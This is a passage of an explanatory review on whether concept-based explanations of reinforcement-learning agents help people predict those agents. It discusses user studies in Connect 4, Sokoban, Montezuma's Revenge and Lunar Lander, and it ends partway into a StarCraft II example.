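# Do concept-based explanations help people predict what a learning agent will do? The evidence from user studies

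## What is a concept-based explanation of an agent, and why might it help people predict the agent?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes a situation, chooses an action and receives a numerical score for the result, and over many attempts it shifts towards actions that score well. Such agents play board games, land simulated spacecraft and pick insulin doses for simulated patients. What an agent has learned is usually stored in a neural network as a long list of numbers adjusted during training, and nobody can tell what the agent will do next by looking at them.

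Concept-based explanations are one of several families of methods for explaining learning agents to people. They explain an agent's decisions in words that people already use for the task. For example, an explanation might say that a game-playing agent dropped its piece in a particular spot because the move "blocks an opponent win", or that a car slowed because it was "close to cyclist". These explanations are meant to help people understand the agent, and a fairly strict test of that understanding is whether people can predict what the agent will do. Researchers have run user studies on these explanations for years, but many of the studies tested something other than prediction.

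### One Connect 4 position

In Connect 4 two players take turns dropping coloured pieces into an upright grid, seven columns wide and six rows high. A piece falls to the lowest free cell of its column. Whoever first lines up four pieces, in any direction, wins. Suppose the agent plays red (R), yellow (Y) has just moved, and the bottom two rows look like this:

```
row 2    .  .  .  R  .  .  .
row 1    .  R  Y  Y  Y  .  .
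column   1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Yellow needs only the bottom cell of column 6 to win, so red has to drop a piece there now.

The *state* is what the agent observes before it decides, here the whole board. The *action* is the column it picks. Wäldchen, Huber and Pokutta (2022), in *Training Characteristic Functions with Reinforcement Learning*, built an agent for this game that receives the board as three grids of zeros and ones, one for each player's pieces and one for the empty cells. A neural network turns the grids into a probability for each of the seven columns, and in competitive play the agent picks the most probable one. This rule for choosing an action from a state is the *policy*. The policy was strong; the version that always saw the full board won 91% of its games against a search program allowed 2,000 simulated games.

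The *reward* is the number an agent receives after an action. A designer can give rewards only at the end of the game or also during it. In *State2Explanation*, Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) gave their Connect 4 agent 10 points for a win, 5 for blocking an opponent's win, 1 for making three in a row, 1 for taking the centre and 0 for other moves.

The *value* of an action adds up everything the agent can expect to earn if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on:

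Q(s, a) = the average of R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward now and R₁ is the reward one step later. The discount γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a win worth 10 points two steps later adds 8.1 to the value. A good agent chooses moves by their value, so it passes up column 4 in this position. A piece there would strengthen red's control of the centre and earn a point immediately, but yellow would then win.

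### The same move, explained three ways

A *saliency map* is a picture that highlights the parts of the input that most influenced the decision. Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, made saliency maps by changing one property of an object in the game, running the network again and measuring how much the output changed. Objects that changed the output more appeared brighter on the map. They told participants that the map was "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall".

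On the Connect 4 board, a good map would highlight yellow's three pieces and leave red's piece in column 4 dim. The reader could see which pieces mattered to the agent, but not why. The same map would also fit an agent that has only learned to drop pieces beside any run of yellow, even one that poses no threat. Maps can also be less selective. In a Go position that *Explain Your Move* (2019) examines, an earlier method highlighted almost every stone on the board, while the paper's own method, SARFA, highlighted the four white stones under attack and the black stones around them. When a map doesn't show the agent's reasons, people make up their own. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2019) collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps, including one that an agent in the driving game Enduro "celebrates in advance" as it nears its target.

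A *reward decomposition* works on the value instead of the input. It splits the agent's expected future reward into named kinds, so that

Q(s, a) = Q_block(s, a) + Q_centre(s, a) + Q_win(s, a) + Q_loss(s, a),

and shows each part as a bar. Take the point scheme above and add a 10-point penalty for losing. Suppose that after the block red has a 40% chance of winning and a 30% chance of losing, and ignore discounting and smaller rewards later in the game. With these invented figures the bars read:

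| Kind of reward | Column 6 | Column 4 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking | +5 | 0 | +5 |
| Centre | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Winning | +4 | 0 | +4 |
| Losing | −3 | −10 | +7 |
| Total | +6 | −9 | +15 |

An ordinary agent has only the total on the bottom line. As *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) points out, that total mixes the factors for and against an action, so it gives no insight into either. The last column is what *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes as a reward difference explanation, which compares two actions on each kind of reward. It shows the reader what the agent expects to gain and give up, and by how much. The explanation leaves out the board, so nothing in the table identifies column 6 as the place where yellow would win. The designer also has to split the reward into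 meaningful kinds before the agent starts learning, as *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes.

For a move like this one, the system of Das and colleagues gives a one-sentence concept-based explanation, "Play column 6 because it blocks the opponent from a win". Unlike the map and the bars, it identifies the threat and what the move does about it. It doesn't show how strongly the agent preferred the move, or what the agent would do if blocking conflicted with another aim.

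Das and colleagues took hundreds of thousands of moves from a trained expert agent and labelled each one using rules about the board. For example, a move counts as a block if the new piece closes off an opponent's three in a row. A fixed template turned each label into an English sentence. They then trained a second neural network to match moves with sentences, and at run time it returns the sentence that fits best. Its input is the board before and after the move, whose turn it was, and whether the game had ended. Any spectator could see all of this, and the network that chose the move is not used to produce the explanation.

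The matching network also picked the wrong sentence 13.9% of the time. It made the most errors on blocks and on rows of three that the opponent had already closed off. Of the 327,638 labelled moves, 160,242 (49%) had no concept. For those moves, the reader gets the explanation "a generic move not tied to a particular strategy".

### What counts as a concept

A concept is roughly a property of a situation or action that people have a word for and that recurs across many situations. Researchers disagree about what other requirements a property must meet to count as a concept.

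*Bridging the Gap* (Sreedharan, Soni and colleagues, 2020) defines a concept loosely, as any fact that a user associates with a state and believes could affect what happens next or the penalty for an action. In the platform game Montezuma's Revenge, "skull on the left" is a concept. If the user proposes a plan such as walking left, the explanation is that the move fails because it requires that there be no skull on the left. This kind of explanation describes the agent's model of the task, that is, which actions are possible and which carry high penalties. It helps people predict the agent to the extent that the agent acts sensibly on that model.

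Das and colleagues set three conditions for a concept. It has to be grounded in human knowledge of the task, like "capturing a queen" in chess rather than "higher Q-value". It has to be relevant to the goal, so "king safety" counts but "Knight in A4" doesn't. And it has to generalise, which rules out a piece-by-piece description of the whole board.

The two definitions lead to different results on the Connect 4 board. For Sreedharan and colleagues, "Red holds the bottom of column 2" is a concept if a user thinks it matters, and it does matter, since it is the reason yellow can win on only one side. It fails the stricter test because it only states where a piece is. "Blocks an opponent win" more or less passes both, but it describes a move, whereas the skull is a fact about the state.

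A person can check a fact about the state before the agent moves. But to predict a move from "blocks an opponent win", the person has to search the columns for one that would block and guess that the agent will choose it.

Concepts may help people predict an agent mainly because they are required to be general. A saliency map or a set of reward bars describes one state, while a concept can apply to thousands. In the labelled data of Das and colleagues, 40,960 moves, or one in eight, have the blocking concept, alone or with another. Someone who learns from a few examples that this agent blocks wins can apply that rule to boards they haven't seen.

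### Explanations added afterwards, and agents built on concepts

Both of these systems add explanations to an existing agent. *Compositional Concept-Based Neuron-Level Interpretability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Huang and Zuo, 2025) does too, but it looks inside the network, at individual units called neurons. It defines a concept as a yes/no function of the state, combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and searches for the combination that best matches when a given neuron is active. In an agent that plays Blackjack, one neuron's activity closely matched "the player's cards add up to between 17 and 21".

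The other approach builds the agent so that its decisions depend only on concepts. *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning* (Raman, Milani and Fang, 2026) describes the usual design. A concept predictor turns the state into a list of yes/no answers, and a policy picks the action from that list alone. A person can trace a bad decision to a wrong answer in the list, or correct the answer while the agent is running. The prototype-wrapper networks of Kenny, Tucker and Shah also take this approach, but with user-defined example situations instead of yes/no questions.

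The concepts certainly take part in such an agent's decisions, but how they combine can remain unclear. In the CartPole task (balancing a pole on a moving cart), the policy that Raman and colleagues trained was a neural network with two layers of 64 units, so a reader who sees the list of concepts still can't see why it led to a particular action.

Someone also has to choose the concepts, and the methods vary. Das and colleagues took theirs from a published analysis of Connect 4 strategy. Sreedharan and colleagues wrote the list for Montezuma's Revenge themselves. For two versions of the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, they had students play and then describe what seemed relevant. Six students produced 25 concepts for one version, and seven produced 38 for the other. Language models can also suggest candidate concepts.

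Raman and colleagues use an algorithm to make the final choice of concepts. It starts with a large bank of candidates and keeps those whose removal would make the agent confuse states that require different actions. Without "the opponent has an open three in a row", for instance, the agent would confuse the position above with a quiet opening.

Let ε be the largest difference in the value of any single action between two states that the chosen concepts describe identically. The best policy that sees only the concepts falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2ε/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9 that is 200ε, a loose guarantee unless ε is tiny. In tests with a quarter of the candidate concepts and error-free concept predictors, the algorithm beat simpler selection methods in four of five tasks.

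These tests measured the agent's score and involved no human forecasters, but the same reasoning applies to people. If the agent acts differently on two boards with the same concept description, someone relying only on that description can't predict both moves correctly. A poor list of concepts therefore limits how accurately people can predict the agent, however well they understand the explanations.

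### From explanation to forecast

Psychologists call a person's beliefs about how a system works, from which the person forecasts its behaviour, a *mental model*. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, put the standard expectation in the form of a hypothesis: good explanations lead to a good mental model, which in turn leads to good performance with the system and the right amount of trust. Anderson and colleagues are choosier about prediction. A good mental model lets a person understand what a system does, they write, and it takes a very good one to predict what it will do. For forecasts the hypothesis comes to four steps:

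1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it reflects what actually produced the decision.
2. The person understands it as intended.
3. The person's mental model of the agent improves.
4. The person forecasts the agent better in new situations.

Each step can fail while the ones before it hold.

An explanation can describe a move correctly without being faithful to how the agent chose it. Suppose the Connect 4 agent has learned only to drop pieces beside runs of yellow. "It blocks the opponent from a win" may fit a particular move, but a reader who relies on it won't notice the problem until their forecast fails and the agent wastes a turn beside a run that was already closed off. Sreedharan and colleagues warn that explanations built from a user's own concepts can easily feed that user's confirmation bias, so they compute a probability that each explanation is correct. For one correct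 explanation in Montezuma's Revenge, that probability was only about 0.51.

Jiang and colleagues check more directly, by changing the state and seeing whether the agent's behavior changes. With a hand worth 20 against a dealer's 9, their Blackjack agent took no more cards, and the neuron for high hands was active. When they changed the hand to 14, the neuron switched off and the agent took another card. This is decent evidence that the concept tracks something in the network, but not proof, because changing the hand also changes the input to every other neuron.

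Concepts should be easier to understand than saliency maps because they are expressed in the reader's own words. Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* that a saliency map works only if the person and the network agree on which features matter for a given outcome. When their participants used SARFA saliency maps to identify the goals of agents in the video game Ms. Pac-Man, the most common answer was wrong for all four goals.

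People also judge their own understanding poorly. Participants' ratings of their understanding did not correlate with their accuracy in that study, and *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reports that users rated their understanding lower after taking a test of their mental model.

A reader can understand a faithful explanation and still learn little about the agent. "It blocks the opponent from a win" explains only one move. If the agent also had an open three in a row, a sound agent would win immediately and ignore the threat, but a reader who had concluded that "this agent blocks" would predict a block. Sentences like this don't rank the concepts, so the reader has to infer the ranking from many examples or from knowledge of the game. Reward bars do include a ranking, which is an advantage. Hoffman and colleagues warn that explanations may even suppress curiosity and reinforce a flawed mental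 model.

A better mental model of a system does not always lead to better predictions. Hoffman and colleagues cite an experiment in which the quality of people's diagrams of a system did not match how well they predicted it, and another in which people ran a simulated industrial process well despite a limited or even incorrect understanding of it. *Don't Explain without Verifying Veracity* (2020), a study of explanations for video recognition, reviews conflicting evidence on whether a better mental model improves performance, but judges that the two correlate overall.

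People can also predict an agent well without a mental model of it. Any decent Connect 4 player expects red to play column 6, because it is the only move that doesn't lose immediately.

The fourth step specifies new situations because an explanation that begins "Play column 6" gives the answer away, so people can't see it while they predict. Anderson and colleagues avoided this problem by showing each explanation after the prediction. At each of 14 decisions, participants saw the state, predicted the agent's choice, and then saw what it did along with the explanation, so an explanation could only help them predict later decisions.

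### What the studies measure

User studies in this field give participants quite different tasks, but the reports often describe all of them as measuring "understanding". These are the main outcomes measured.

| Outcome | What the participant does | Does it count as predicting the agent? |
|---|---|---|
| Own play | Plays the game or does the task, for a score | No |
| Action forecast | Says what the agent will do next | Yes |
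| Failure forecast | Says whether the agent will succeed or fail in a given situation | Yes |
| Goal identification | Picks, from a list, the goal the agent learned to pursue | Indirectly |
| Picking out a flawed agent | Says which agent has a defect | Indirectly |
| Trust rating | Rates, on a scale, how far they trust the agent | No |
| Reliance | Accepts the agent's decision or overrides it | Indirectly |

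A prediction can cover an agent's next action or a plan of many moves. Anderson and colleagues asked people which object the agent would attack next. *CausalXRL* (2026) showed people a position from a strategy game and asked them to choose the agent's plan from eight options, such as building a barracks and then more workers. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, note that the next action alone can be easy to guess and gives little information about an agent that takes hundreds of actions to reach its goal.

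That complaint led Towers and colleagues to use goal identification. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different rewards, including one for losing a life as fast as possible, and asked people which goal a given agent was pursuing. They describe this as predicting the goal. Under the stricter definition of prediction used here, it tests people's mental model of the agent without testing whether they can predict its actions, because someone who correctly answers "it wants to eat dots" may still not know whether it will turn left or right. Similarly, picking out a flawed agent shows that a person has noticed something wrong, but not that they could say when the agent will next go wrong.

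Gyevnar and Towers object that researchers often claim success based on trust ratings, which record users' opinions, without testing whether the explanation served its purpose. Some studies measure both opinions and prediction. *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), on teams of agents in tasks such as search and rescue, counted correct answers to prediction questions and reported ratings of the explanations separately.

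Reliance is more informative than a rating because it is behaviour. If people rely on the agent where it is right and step in where it is wrong, which researchers call calibrated trust, they must have some sense of when it will fail. But the decision to step in also depends on how serious a mistake would be, so a cautious person may override an agent they fully expect to succeed.

Das and colleagues measured how well participants played Connect 4 themselves, which is the outcome furthest from prediction. The participants did not know that the expert player they watched was a learning agent. A beginner can take the explanation "it blocks the opponent from a win" as advice and play better without forming any belief about what the expert would do next.

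## Do people who read concept explanations get better at the task themselves?

Two of the best-known user studies of concept explanations, by Sreedharan and colleagues and by Das and colleagues, had participants do the task themselves. People who read concept explanations mostly did better than people who saw something else, and some of the gains were large. But neither study tested whether participants could predict what the agent would do.

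### How the search finds a missing condition

The method of Sreedharan and colleagues explains to a user why the plan they suggest is worse than the agent's. In their version of Montezuma's Revenge, the agent plans to climb down to the lowest level, jump over a skull and fetch a key, at a total cost of 20. A user might ask why the agent doesn't walk left through the skull, or attack it. A simulator shows that walking left fails and that attacking has a much higher cost, but it is harder to explain why in the user's own concepts.

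For an action that fails, the search works by elimination:

1. List every concept that is false in the state where the action failed. Each one is a candidate for the missing condition. The list includes negated concepts such as "no skull on the left".
2. Collect nearby states by taking random walks from states in the two plans, and try the action in each.
3. If the action works in a state where a candidate is false, cross that candidate off, because the action evidently doesn't need it.
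4. Report a candidate that survives. If none does, the user's list of concepts is incomplete.

Suppose a player in Sokoban tries to push the box up and fails. Three concepts are false at that moment: "the switch is on", "there is a wall on the left" and "the player is above the switch". The search then finds a state where the same push works with no wall on the left, and another where it works with the player below the switch. The push therefore doesn't require either of those concepts, which leaves only "the switch is on", so the explanation is that the push failed because the switch was off.

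The programs that detect concepts make occasional mistakes, although they were right on more than 99% of test cases on average. The version that Sreedharan and colleagues ran therefore keeps a probability for each candidate and drops it only below 1%. Let p be the share of all states in which a concept is true. Each time the action works in a state where the concept is true, and leaving detector errors aside, the odds that the action requires the concept change as follows:

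new odds = old odds × 1/p

If the system starts with 50% confidence in a concept that is true in half of all states, ten successes raise that confidence to 99.9%. For a concept that is true in 99% of states, they raise it only to about 53%, because the concept would nearly always have been true anyway. This is why the system's confidence in correct explanations such as "not on a rope" was barely above 50% on the first screen of Montezuma's Revenge. It still chose them because it had eliminated everything else.

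A second search handles plans that would work but cost too much. For each step, it looks for concepts that guarantee a minimum cost, estimated as the action's lowest cost in any sampled state where those concepts are true. It starts with one concept per step and allows more until the minimum costs add up to more than the total cost of the agent's plan. For the attack on the skull, the explanation is that attacking when a skull is on the left costs at least 500.

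Both searches need only a simulator of the task, the concept detectors and the two plans, and neither uses the policy that chooses the agent's moves. In the Sokoban examples, Sreedharan and colleagues produced both plans by playing the game themselves. The resulting explanations are true of the game regardless of who is playing it.

### Which explanation people preferred

In the first user test, 40 students each saw a plan, a worse alternative and two explanations of why the alternative was worse, then chose the explanation they found more useful. Twenty saw failed actions from Montezuma's Revenge, where the concept explanation gave the missing condition and the simpler one gave only the state and the fact that the action was impossible there. The other 20 saw costly Sokoban plans, where the simpler explanation listed the exact cost of each step.

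Nineteen of 20 participants preferred the concept explanation for failed actions. For costly plans, the paper's main results table reports 16 of 20, but its appendix reports 14 of 20. A two-sided test against a coin flip gives p = 0.012 for 16 and p = 0.12 for 14, and most researchers wouldn't count the latter as a reliable preference. The paper reports p = 0.03, which matches neither count.

Participants also rated how complete their chosen explanation was, giving average scores of 3.5 out of 5 for failed actions and 3.2 for costs. The few who commented mostly wanted to know more about the model of the task, such as which actions would have been possible in the state where the plan failed.

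### Solving Sokoban with a switch

In the second test, participants themselves played a version of Sokoban in which they had to turn on a switch before they could push the box. Everyone first learned five concepts and took a quiz on them. They then had three minutes to solve the puzzle, with a bonus for the fastest. Anyone who tried to push the box with the switch off saw an explanation and had to start again.

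One group got the concept explanation, which gave the missing condition, and the other got a saliency map. Sreedharan and colleagues made the maps from an agent they trained on the game, and told participants that the bright areas were where an AI agent would focus when acting in that state. The bright areas always included the switch.

| | Concept explanation (23 people) | Saliency map (25 people) | p |
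|---|---|---|---|
| Time to finish | 43.8 ± 12.6 seconds | 134.2 ± 61.7 seconds | 0.021 |
| Steps to finish | 35.9 ± 9.7 | 52.6 ± 11.1 | 0.038 |

The appendix identifies the ± values as 95% confidence intervals, which describe the uncertainty of the average and are much narrower than the spread between people. Misreading them as standard deviations would make the difference in time look huge, at about two standard deviations, and would imply a p-value far below 0.001. Converting the intervals gives standard deviations of roughly 29 and 150 seconds. The effect size, meaning the difference between the averages divided by the pooled standard deviation, is then still respectable, at about 0.8 for time and 0.7 for steps.

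The conversion also shows that some people in the saliency group must have run well past the three-minute limit. If everyone had finished in time, a group averaging 134 seconds could not have had a standard deviation above about 80 seconds. A few very slow players may account for much of the threefold difference in time, so the step counts, which differ by a factor of 1.5, are probably the better guide. The saliency group also spent about twice as long on each step, which would fit with people puzzling over the picture.

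Sreedharan and colleagues discarded 12 of the original 60 responses because those participants hadn't reported looking at the explanation. This is understandable, but excluding people after they have been randomly assigned to groups can undo some of the benefit of randomizing. A player who happened to turn on the switch first would never have seen an explanation, so the rule may have removed some of the fastest players. It may also have removed people who gave up on a confusing picture, who were probably slow. The effect on the comparison depends on how many of each kind were removed from each group.

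A bigger limitation is that nobody played without an explanation, so the test can't show whether the concept explanation helped players or the map hindered them. One group was told in words which rule they had just broken, while the other had to work out from a picture of an agent's attention that the switch mattered, and then what to do with it. Given that difference in help, it is unsurprising that the first group was faster.

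### From chess hints to Connect 4

The study by Das and colleagues grew out of earlier work on teaching people chess. In *Leveraging Rationales to Improve Human Task Performance*, Das and Chernova (2020) asked whether a program that plays better than its user could make the user a better player. They distinguished explanations, which show how a system works internally, from rationales, which give sensible reasons in ordinary language without describing those workings. They wanted rationales because they aimed to teach the player.

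Sixty people played chess endgames on three consecutive days. They played nine games each day, and three of the four groups got help in the middle three. One group saw the best move highlighted. Another also read a reason for the move, drawn from the factors that the chess program Stockfish uses to evaluate a position. The last group's reasons could also mention captures, checks and checkmates, which those factors did not explicitly include.

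Only the fourth group won significantly more often than the group without help. It also won more often than the group that saw highlighted moves, although its moves did not rank significantly higher by Stockfish's ratings. Reasons drawn from Stockfish's evaluation alone gave no significant improvement over no help or highlighted moves. The two groups that read reasons did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't prove that the additions made the difference. Still, the reasons that went beyond Stockfish's evaluation had the clearest benefit. That is no problem for teaching chess, but it could be a problem for predicting a program, since readers might come to expect the program's evaluation to include factors that it doesn't.

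### What participants learned from the Connect 4 expert

Das and colleagues applied the idea to agents trained by reinforcement learning. Their system matches moves with sentences using a *joint embedding*, in which one part of a neural network turns a move into a list of 16 numbers and another part turns a sentence into a list of the same length. Training pulls the two lists together when the sentence fits the move and pushes them apart when it doesn't, with eight wrong sentences for every right one. To explain a new move, the system picks the sentence whose list is closest to the move's list.

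The Connect 4 study had 75 novice participants in five groups of 15. (Another nine people started but didn't finish.) Each participant played two practice games and three scored games, watched an expert play three games, and then played three more scored games. Both the expert and the participants' opponent were trained agents. The groups differed only in what they saw alongside the expert's moves.

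| What participants saw with each expert move | Average change in score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | −0.039 | 0.222 |
| The move to be played | −0.041 | 0.114 |
| The move and its value compared with all other moves | −0.104 | 0.346 |
| A concept sentence chosen by hand-written rules | +0.256 | 0.318 |
| A concept sentence chosen by the matching network | +0.215 | 0.194 |

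Only the two groups that read concept sentences improved. The groups differed overall (F(4, 70) = 8.56, p < 0.001), and the group that read the network's sentences did better than each of the three alternatives in follow-up tests that allow for multiple comparisons. The averages and standard deviations in the appendix give somewhat weaker results than the printed tests. The comparison with no explanation has t = 2.75 when recomputed from those figures, instead of 3.08, which is just short of the usual threshold of about 2.80. But pooling the two concept groups against the other three gives a t of about 5, so the overall finding doesn't depend on that one comparison.

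The network's sentences worked about as well as those from the hand-written rules, even though the network picks the wrong sentence roughly one time in seven. People can apparently still learn when some explanations are wrong, at least in Connect 4. The group that saw the value of every move had the lowest average, so people didn't learn to play from numbers that rank the expert's options. The numbers might have helped people guess the expert's next move, but the study didn't test that.

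### A score built from the same concepts

The score in this study is not the share of games won. It adds up the points a participant earned during a game and divides by the number of moves:

score = (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / N

Here R₁ is the points for the first move and N is the number of moves the participant made. Das and colleagues used the same points to train agents, from 1 for taking the centre to 10 for a win. The reported change is the average over the three later games minus the average over the three earlier ones.

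In this invented game, the participant plays red and moves first.

| Red's move | What it does | Points | Yellow's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column 4 | Takes the centre | 1 | Column 4 |
| Column 3 | Nothing that scores | 0 | Column 2 |
| Column 5 | Makes three in a row | 1 | Column 6 |
| Column 7 | Nothing that scores | 0 | Column 5 |
| Column 1 | Nothing that scores | 0 | Column 3 |
| Column 6 | Blocks yellow's three in a row | 5 | Column 2, and wins |

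The final board looks like this:

```
row 2    .  Y  Y  Y  Y  R  .
row 1    R  Y  R  R  R  Y  R
column   1  2  3  4  5  6  7
```

Red scores 7 points in 6 moves, or 1.17 per move, and loses. Most of the points come from a block that couldn't stop yellow, whose three in a row was open at both ends. Red's mistake was the fifth move, when a piece in column 3 would have prevented the double threat. That piece would have earned no points, because yellow didn't yet have three in a row to block.

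A second participant might claim the centre once, make one three in a row and win on the twelfth move without having to block. That game scores 12/12, or 1.0, which is less than the lost game's score.

Participants scored an average of 0.254 points more per move with the network's sentences than with no explanation. Over a ten-move game, that is about 2.5 points, equivalent to one more block every two games. Novices probably didn't win often against a trained opponent, so much of the improvement may well have come from blocks, though the published averages don't separate blocks from wins.

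Participants earned points for four things, the same four that the concept sentences give as reasons for good moves. Those who read that a move "blocks the opponent from a win" or "provides center dominance" were in effect reading the scoring criteria, while the other groups had to work them out by watching. A higher score therefore shows that people picked up the behaviours in the sentences, but not necessarily that they got better at winning. The chess study tested that better by counting wins.

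Blocking a win is good Connect 4 by anyone's standard, and taking the centre usually is too. The overlap also can't be the full explanation, because the second game Das and colleagues tested had the same kind of overlap, and the plain sentences didn't help at all there.

### Why plain sentences failed in Lunar Lander

In Lunar Lander, the player lands a spacecraft on a pad by firing the left, right or main engine, or none. The 105 participants, not counting 13 who didn't finish or made no effort, were split into seven groups of 15. They followed the same procedure as in Connect 4 but watched the expert for only one game. They were again scored with the points used to train the agent, which depend on things like the craft's position, speed and tilt. Das and colleagues took their concepts from these same factors.

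People who read the plain concept sentences did no better than those who got no explanation. The average change was −0.043 with the sentences and −0.051 without an explanation. The groups that saw only the move, or the move with its value, did about equally badly. The system chose the right sentence almost every time, so retrieval errors don't explain the result.

The sentences were accurate but nearly always the same. Of the 323,507 moves in the labelled data, all but 809 had the same three reasons: the move brought the craft closer to the centre, reduced its speed and reduced its tilt. Those reasons could be given for firing a side engine, firing the main engine or doing nothing, sometimes with another reason about fuel or the landing legs. Because they fit every action, they do not help people choose one, and they would not help people predict what the agent will do next.

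Das and colleagues tried two remedies. *Information filtering* removes reasons that aren't urgent. For example, it keeps the reason about position only if the craft has drifted more than 0.15 units from the centre, and the reason about tilt only if the tilt is outside a narrow range. The researchers set these thresholds by hand after observing a trained agent's behaviour. *Temporal grouping* combines repeated patterns into one instruction, such as "For the next 4 steps, alternate firing left and right engine to decrease tilt".

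The average change was +0.034 with filtering alone, +0.100 with grouping alone, and +0.156 with both. The combined version significantly outperformed no explanation, the move alone, the move with its value, and the plain concept sentences (p < 0.05 for each). No significant advantage was reported for filtering or grouping alone.

Grouping may have helped because the game moves too fast for people to follow advice one step at a time, but they can copy a pattern that lasts several steps. The grouped sentences also describe the agent's behaviour more fully than the plain ones, because the system makes them by analysing a run of the agent's actual moves. If any of the explanations in this study could help with prediction, the grouped sentences are good candidates. But with one game to watch and 15 people per group, the study was unlikely to detect anything except a large effect.

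### Everyone thought they had improved

After the last game, participants rated whether they had improved after watching the expert. Those who had received explanations also rated whether the expert's reasoning had helped them understand the game. Agreement was high in every group for both games, including the groups whose average scores had fallen. Das and colleagues attribute this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, the tendency of people with little skill to overestimate themselves.

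The wording may have contributed, because the statement about improvement mentioned "seeing the expert's provided reasoning", which suggests that the reasoning was useful, and one group hadn't received any. In the chess study, Das and Chernova asked more neutrally whether people had improved in that session, and the group with the fullest reasons gave higher ratings than the groups without reasons on all three days. Self-ratings therefore sometimes follow performance, but in the Connect 4 and Lunar Lander studies, relying on self-ratings would have made every explanation look like a success.

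### Learning a task and predicting an agent

There are reasons to treat task performance as a sign of understanding. Sreedharan and colleagues wanted to know whether their explanations helped people understand the task, and solving it tests that directly. They cite Hoffman and colleagues in support of measuring understanding. For Das and colleagues, a concept explanation should help a person reason about how useful an action is in a given state, so someone who has absorbed it should choose better actions. They also aimed to improve people's understanding of the agent's decisions, but when they interpret the Connect 4 result, they write that participants came to understand Connect 4 better. The data support the claim that participants understood the game better much more than the claim that they understood the agent's decisions better.

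Hoffman and colleagues are more cautious than the citation might suggest. They treat the idea that good performance indicates a good mental model as a hypothesis "not to be taken for granted". They suggest testing it on 10 to 12 participants by measuring their mental models directly and checking whether those with better models also perform better. If so, later studies can use performance as a substitute. Neither of the two studies discussed here reports such a check. Hoffman and colleagues also list correct predictions of what the AI will do as a separate measure from success at the task. They had in mind people working with an AI system, whereas the participants in these two studies played alone.

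In the Sokoban test, participants made a mistake, and the concept explanation gave them the rule they had broken. They never had to think about what an agent would do. Someone could use the rule to predict that an agent will turn on the switch before pushing, but only by assuming that the agent has learned the game properly.

The rule is even less useful for predicting the agent when the agent has a real choice. Sreedharan and colleagues also built a version of the puzzle in which a push costs 10 with the switch off and 1 with it on, and every other step costs 1. If the box needs two pushes, turning on the switch saves 18, so a detour of up to 17 extra steps is worth it. An ideal agent would make that detour, but a trained agent might have learned to go straight for the box, or to visit the switch however far away it is. Someone who knows the rule perfectly still has to watch the agent to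 find out what it learned.

Das and colleagues hid from the Connect 4 participants that the expert was an agent so that attitudes towards AI wouldn't affect the results, which makes sense in a study of learning. Some participants probably still formed beliefs about "the expert", but no question tested those beliefs.

Suppose the expert blocked horizontal threats but ignored vertical ones. The sentences explaining its horizontal blocks would still be correct. Participants who read them would learn to block, might well block vertical threats too, and would score higher. But because of this new skill, they would probably expect the expert to block vertical threats as well, and they would be wrong in just the kind of position where a correct prediction is most valuable.

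People can also learn to predict an agent without getting better at the task. Someone might notice that an agent always plays next to its previous piece, and predict its moves almost perfectly, without learning anything about how to win. Skill at the task and skill at prediction go together when the agent plays well and the position has one clearly best move, but in other cases a person can have one without the other.

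The researchers could easily have added a prediction question to the Connect 4 study by pausing the expert's third game before each move and asking where the next piece would go. The expert's move would then have shown whether the answer was right. Gyevnar and Towers suggest harder versions that ask for the next several actions or for the action the agent considers worst. Asking for the expert's current aim, such as blocking or building a row, would be closer to the concept sentences, but Gyevnar and Towers know of no objective way to establish an agent's true sub-goal.

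## Do concept explanations improve forecasts of the agent's next action?

In several studies that asked people to predict an agent's next action, those who had seen a good explanation usually predicted better than those who hadn't. The best evidence comes from a strategy game, where explanations that linked an action to the agent's goal reduced people's errors by between a quarter and a half. Other studies report larger gains, but their participants could often find the answer in the explanation in front of them.

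### How much better than guessing?

Suppose a driving agent goes straight in 60% of the situations on a test. Someone who always answers "straight" scores 60% without knowing anything else about the agent. A participant who scores 70% has closed only a quarter of the gap between that guess and a perfect score:

corrected accuracy = (accuracy − base rate) / (1 − base rate) = (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25

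The *base rate* is the share of test questions for which the agent's most common action is the right answer. A corrected accuracy of 0 means the participant did no better than someone who always gives that answer, and a negative value means they did worse. If the agent chose equally often among three actions, an accuracy of 70% would close 55% of the gap between the base rate and a perfect score.

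The base rate has to come from the test questions rather than the agent's behaviour in general, because researchers tend to test people on moments when something interesting happens. If a study doesn't report it, the accuracy of participants who saw no explanation can replace it in the formula. This is arguably a better baseline, since it includes what people can work out from common sense and knowledge of the game. The formula then gives the share of errors that the explanation removed.

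### Reading a forecast or making one

It also matters whether people can see the explanation while they predict. A test that keeps it on the screen measures how well they can use it, while a test that removes it and presents new situations makes them rely on what they have learned about the agent.

Predicting an agent's next action is useful both with the explanation in view and without it. An operator who supervises a robot through a display of explanations only needs to do the former. But a test with the explanation in view is trivially easy if the explanation names the action, as "Play column 6" does. People also learn little else about the agent from knowing its next action. In a study by Towers and colleagues, people who were given descriptions of an agent's next action identified its goal 28.7% of the time, against 25% for random guessing.

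### Following causes to the agent's goal

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) tested forecasts that people made without the explanation in view. They trained an agent on a simplified version of StarCraft II, a game in which players build a base and an army and attack each other. The agent had four actions: build supply depots, build barracks, train marines and attack.

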